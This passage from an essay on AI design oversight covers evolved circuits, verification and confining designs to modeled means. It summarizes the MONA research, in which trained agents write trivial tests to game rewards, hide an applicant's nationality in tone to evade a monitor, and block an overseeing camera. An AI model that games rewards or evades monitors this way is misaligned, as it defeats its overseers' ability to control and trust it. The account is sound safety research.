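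A demonstration would quickly convince the reviewer that the machine cools a room, but wouldn't reveal every side effect. Engineers used chlorofluorocarbons in cooling equipment for more than forty years before chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

### A planner that understands the effect

A blind search cannot prepare a design for conditions that were never part of the test, and most of the evolved circuits got worse or stopped working when those conditions changed. The circuits therefore don't support the idea that designs based on unmodeled effects are robust.

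A planner that understands an effect can calculate how the effect varies. Suppose the tone discriminator keeps time by leaking charge, though this is only a guess, and the leak rate doubles with every 10 °C of warming. A planner could set the changeover at 158 microseconds, a factor of 3.2 from both pulse lengths, and calculate that the circuit would tolerate about 17 °C of warming or cooling. If that was too little, it could add a correction.

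Such a design might pass every transplant test and still rely on an effect outside its reviewers' model. In the earlier illustration, a pass lowered the probability of an unmodeled dependence from 20 percent to 7 percent, because only 30 percent of the circuits with such a dependence passed, compared with 95 percent of other circuits. If a planner raised that 30 percent to 95 percent, a pass would leave the probability at 20 percent.

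Comparing the design with a simulation could still reveal that it depends on unmodeled effects. But reviewers can compare only the behavior they think to measure, and a design could match the simulation on all of it and have another effect they overlooked.

The planner might not need new physics, because combinations of known effects that nobody has worked out might be enough. Well-tested laws such as the conservation of energy would still limit what it could do. If it chooses the plan that scores highest in its own model, the optimizer's curse applies to it too, and some of its strange plans would fail.

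Bostrom recognizes that blind search is far from such a planner. He considered the search programs of 2014 harmless because they were too weak to find something like a weapon several generations ahead of its time. Even conceiving of such a plan would probably require a model of the world at least as rich as an ordinary adult's. More computing power alone would not be enough, because the number of possible plans grows too fast. With 100 choices at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{40}$ possible plans. The evolved circuits can't show that a program has such a model of the world, so that claim needs evidence about the program's own abilities.

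### Checking can be easier than designing

One reply to the argument is that people can often check an answer they couldn't have found. Finding the first prime factor of 8,051 by trying primes in order takes 23 divisions, but confirming the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Bostrom notes that people could use even an untrustworthy oracle, a system that only answers questions, for answers that are hard to find but easy to verify. The TDRS-C antenna is an engineering example, since the team could check the result of a very long search by building and measuring it.

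Multiplying two proposed factors of 8,051 is enough to verify them because their product is the only criterion. Testing whether a plan achieves its goal can be similarly simple. Showing that the plan has no effects people would object to is much harder, because the reviewer has to consider every effect, including those that contribute nothing to the goal. An equivalence check on a circuit like AlphaEvolve's avoids this difficulty only because it covers the circuit's outputs and no other effects.

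Relying on checks therefore means giving up some good designs whose important properties nobody can check. A designer may save some of them by asking for an explanation with a testable prediction, like the one the language model gave when it repaired a chip layout for Zhou and Sengupta.

### Confinement to well-modeled means

Designers can also limit the means a design may use. Bird and Layzell identify three features their radio shared with Pask's iron threads. The experimenters built and tested both devices in a real environment, the basic parts were not limited to roles the experimenters had specified, and those parts responded to many kinds of stimulus. Removing any one of them would probably have prevented the radio from evolving. Scoring in simulation removes the real environment, digital design rules fix each part's role, and shielding blocks outside stimuli.

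Scoring designs in simulation is enough to keep a blind search from exploiting effects that the simulator leaves out. But a knowledgeable planner might have learned about those effects elsewhere, so its designs have to be restricted as well. Reviewers could accept only parts, arrangements and operating conditions that a tested model covers. They wouldn't need to understand the whole design. For example, they can reject a circuit because it has loops without a clock, even if they don't know what the circuit does.

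According to Arbital, a central difficulty with this approach for oracles is that people must drastically restrict the system's options and also know that they have succeeded. The computer is a physical object with effects its programmers may not have considered, so restricting what the program may output doesn't automatically restrict everything the machine does.

Confinement also reduces performance. The conventional tone discriminator sketched earlier might need two or three times as many cells as Thompson's circuit. Confinement can exclude valid strange designs too, depending on the rule. Allowing only familiar antennas would have excluded the ST5 antenna, whereas allowing any wire arrangement that NEC4 can calculate accurately would have kept it. Engineers have usually tested their models on conventional designs, so some valid strange designs will fall outside the tested range until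 someone runs more tests.

### Rewarding steps that people approve

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train AI systems so that they learn only long-term strategies their overseers understand. The method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program takes a series of actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behavior to earn more.

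Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to increase the sum of present and future rewards, sometimes with less weight on later ones. MONA counts only the present reward and an approval score:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T, \qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + A_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $A_t$ is the overseers' estimate of how much the action will help later, made without observing what happens. Under ordinary training, an early action gets credit for whatever it later makes possible, even if nobody understands the connection. MONA gives that credit only if the overseers expect the action to help. This is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more actions together earn a high reward for something the designers didn't want.

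In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that trivial code could pass. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Training with MONA, which used the same rewards for each step, led to a lower total reward but better results on the held-back tests, on average over ten runs of each method.

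In a second experiment, the model had to judge invented loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. It rewrote each application without the nationality and then decided from that text alone, while a monitor penalized any discussion of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the correct decision matched nationality every time but matched cash flow only 70 percent of the time.

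Ordinary training produced scores that should have been impossible without knowing the applicant's nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The tone of the rewritten text conveyed the nationality. In one example, the applicant was a teacher who had $355 left after a year's expenses. Her summary mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was Welsh, but "very little disposable income" when she was English. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced the score after ordinary training and made almost no difference after MONA. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

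Tone was essentially an unmodeled effect for the monitor. But the monitor's penalties may not have caused this behavior. When Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the penalties, so that the model earned rewards for mentioning nationality, the result was much the same.

In the third experiment, an agent on a small simulated grid earned 1 point for each of two boxes it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the round when it saw a box go in, so the agent was supposed to push in only one. If it first blocked the camera with a box, it could push in both, which raised its score if this took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents trained to plan far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. Its approval scores came from a calculation based on the intended behavior. When Farquhar and colleagues added large errors to those scores,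 the agent could still perform well without blocking the camera if they let it plan somewhat further ahead.

The approval must not depend on actual outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, an unchanged copy of the model finished each task, and the copy's result determined the approval score. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone.

MONA judges a series of actions by what overseers expect to come of them, roughly as an engineer might score a design in simulation. An effect the overseers don't know about can't raise their approval, but an error in their expectations can, much as a simulator artifact can raise a design's score. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system would still benefit from making a human rater think an action will turn out well.

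MONA also doesn't prevent undesired behavior within a single step. Thompson's search gave each circuit one measured score, so MONA would have had no later rewards to remove, and the search could still have used the same unmodeled effect. To prevent that, overseers would have to score a proposed circuit by predicting its performance instead of measuring it.

### What each restriction excludes

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback of MONA with a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who recognized after the game that it was brilliant. Overseers would probably not have approved it in advance. Yet the move depended only on the rules of Go, which are a complete model of the game, so in that respect it resembles the ST5 antenna.

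| Restriction | Tone discriminator | ST5 antenna | AlphaGo's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only familiar forms | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| Only means that a tested model covers | excluded | allowed | allowed |
| Only what overseers approve in advance, with no measured score | excluded | allowed if they trust the simulation | excluded unless they trust the program's own evaluation |

Overseers could approve more strategies if they relied on a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. But they would have to make sure it predicted the right thing. In the loan experiment, traders might notice that the summaries conveyed nationality and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the method was forbidden.

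Another option is to let the AI system finish its plan in a detailed simulator and reward the simulated result. Farquhar and colleagues note that this removes any incentive to use real effects the simulator lacks. But they think it gives up most of MONA's benefit, because training can again favor strategies that people don't understand.

Whether to exclude such strategies depends on how often they are harmful and how serious the harm is. Suppose a fraction $q$ of them would each cause a loss $L$, and the others would each bring a gain $g$. Excluding them all is worthwhile on average if

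$$qL > (1-q)\,g.$$

If the loss from a harmful design is 100 times the gain from a valid one, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain once more than about 1 percent of designs are harmful. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged the possible harm from existing systems too limited to justify using MONA, and they recommended monitoring more closely for reward hacking first.
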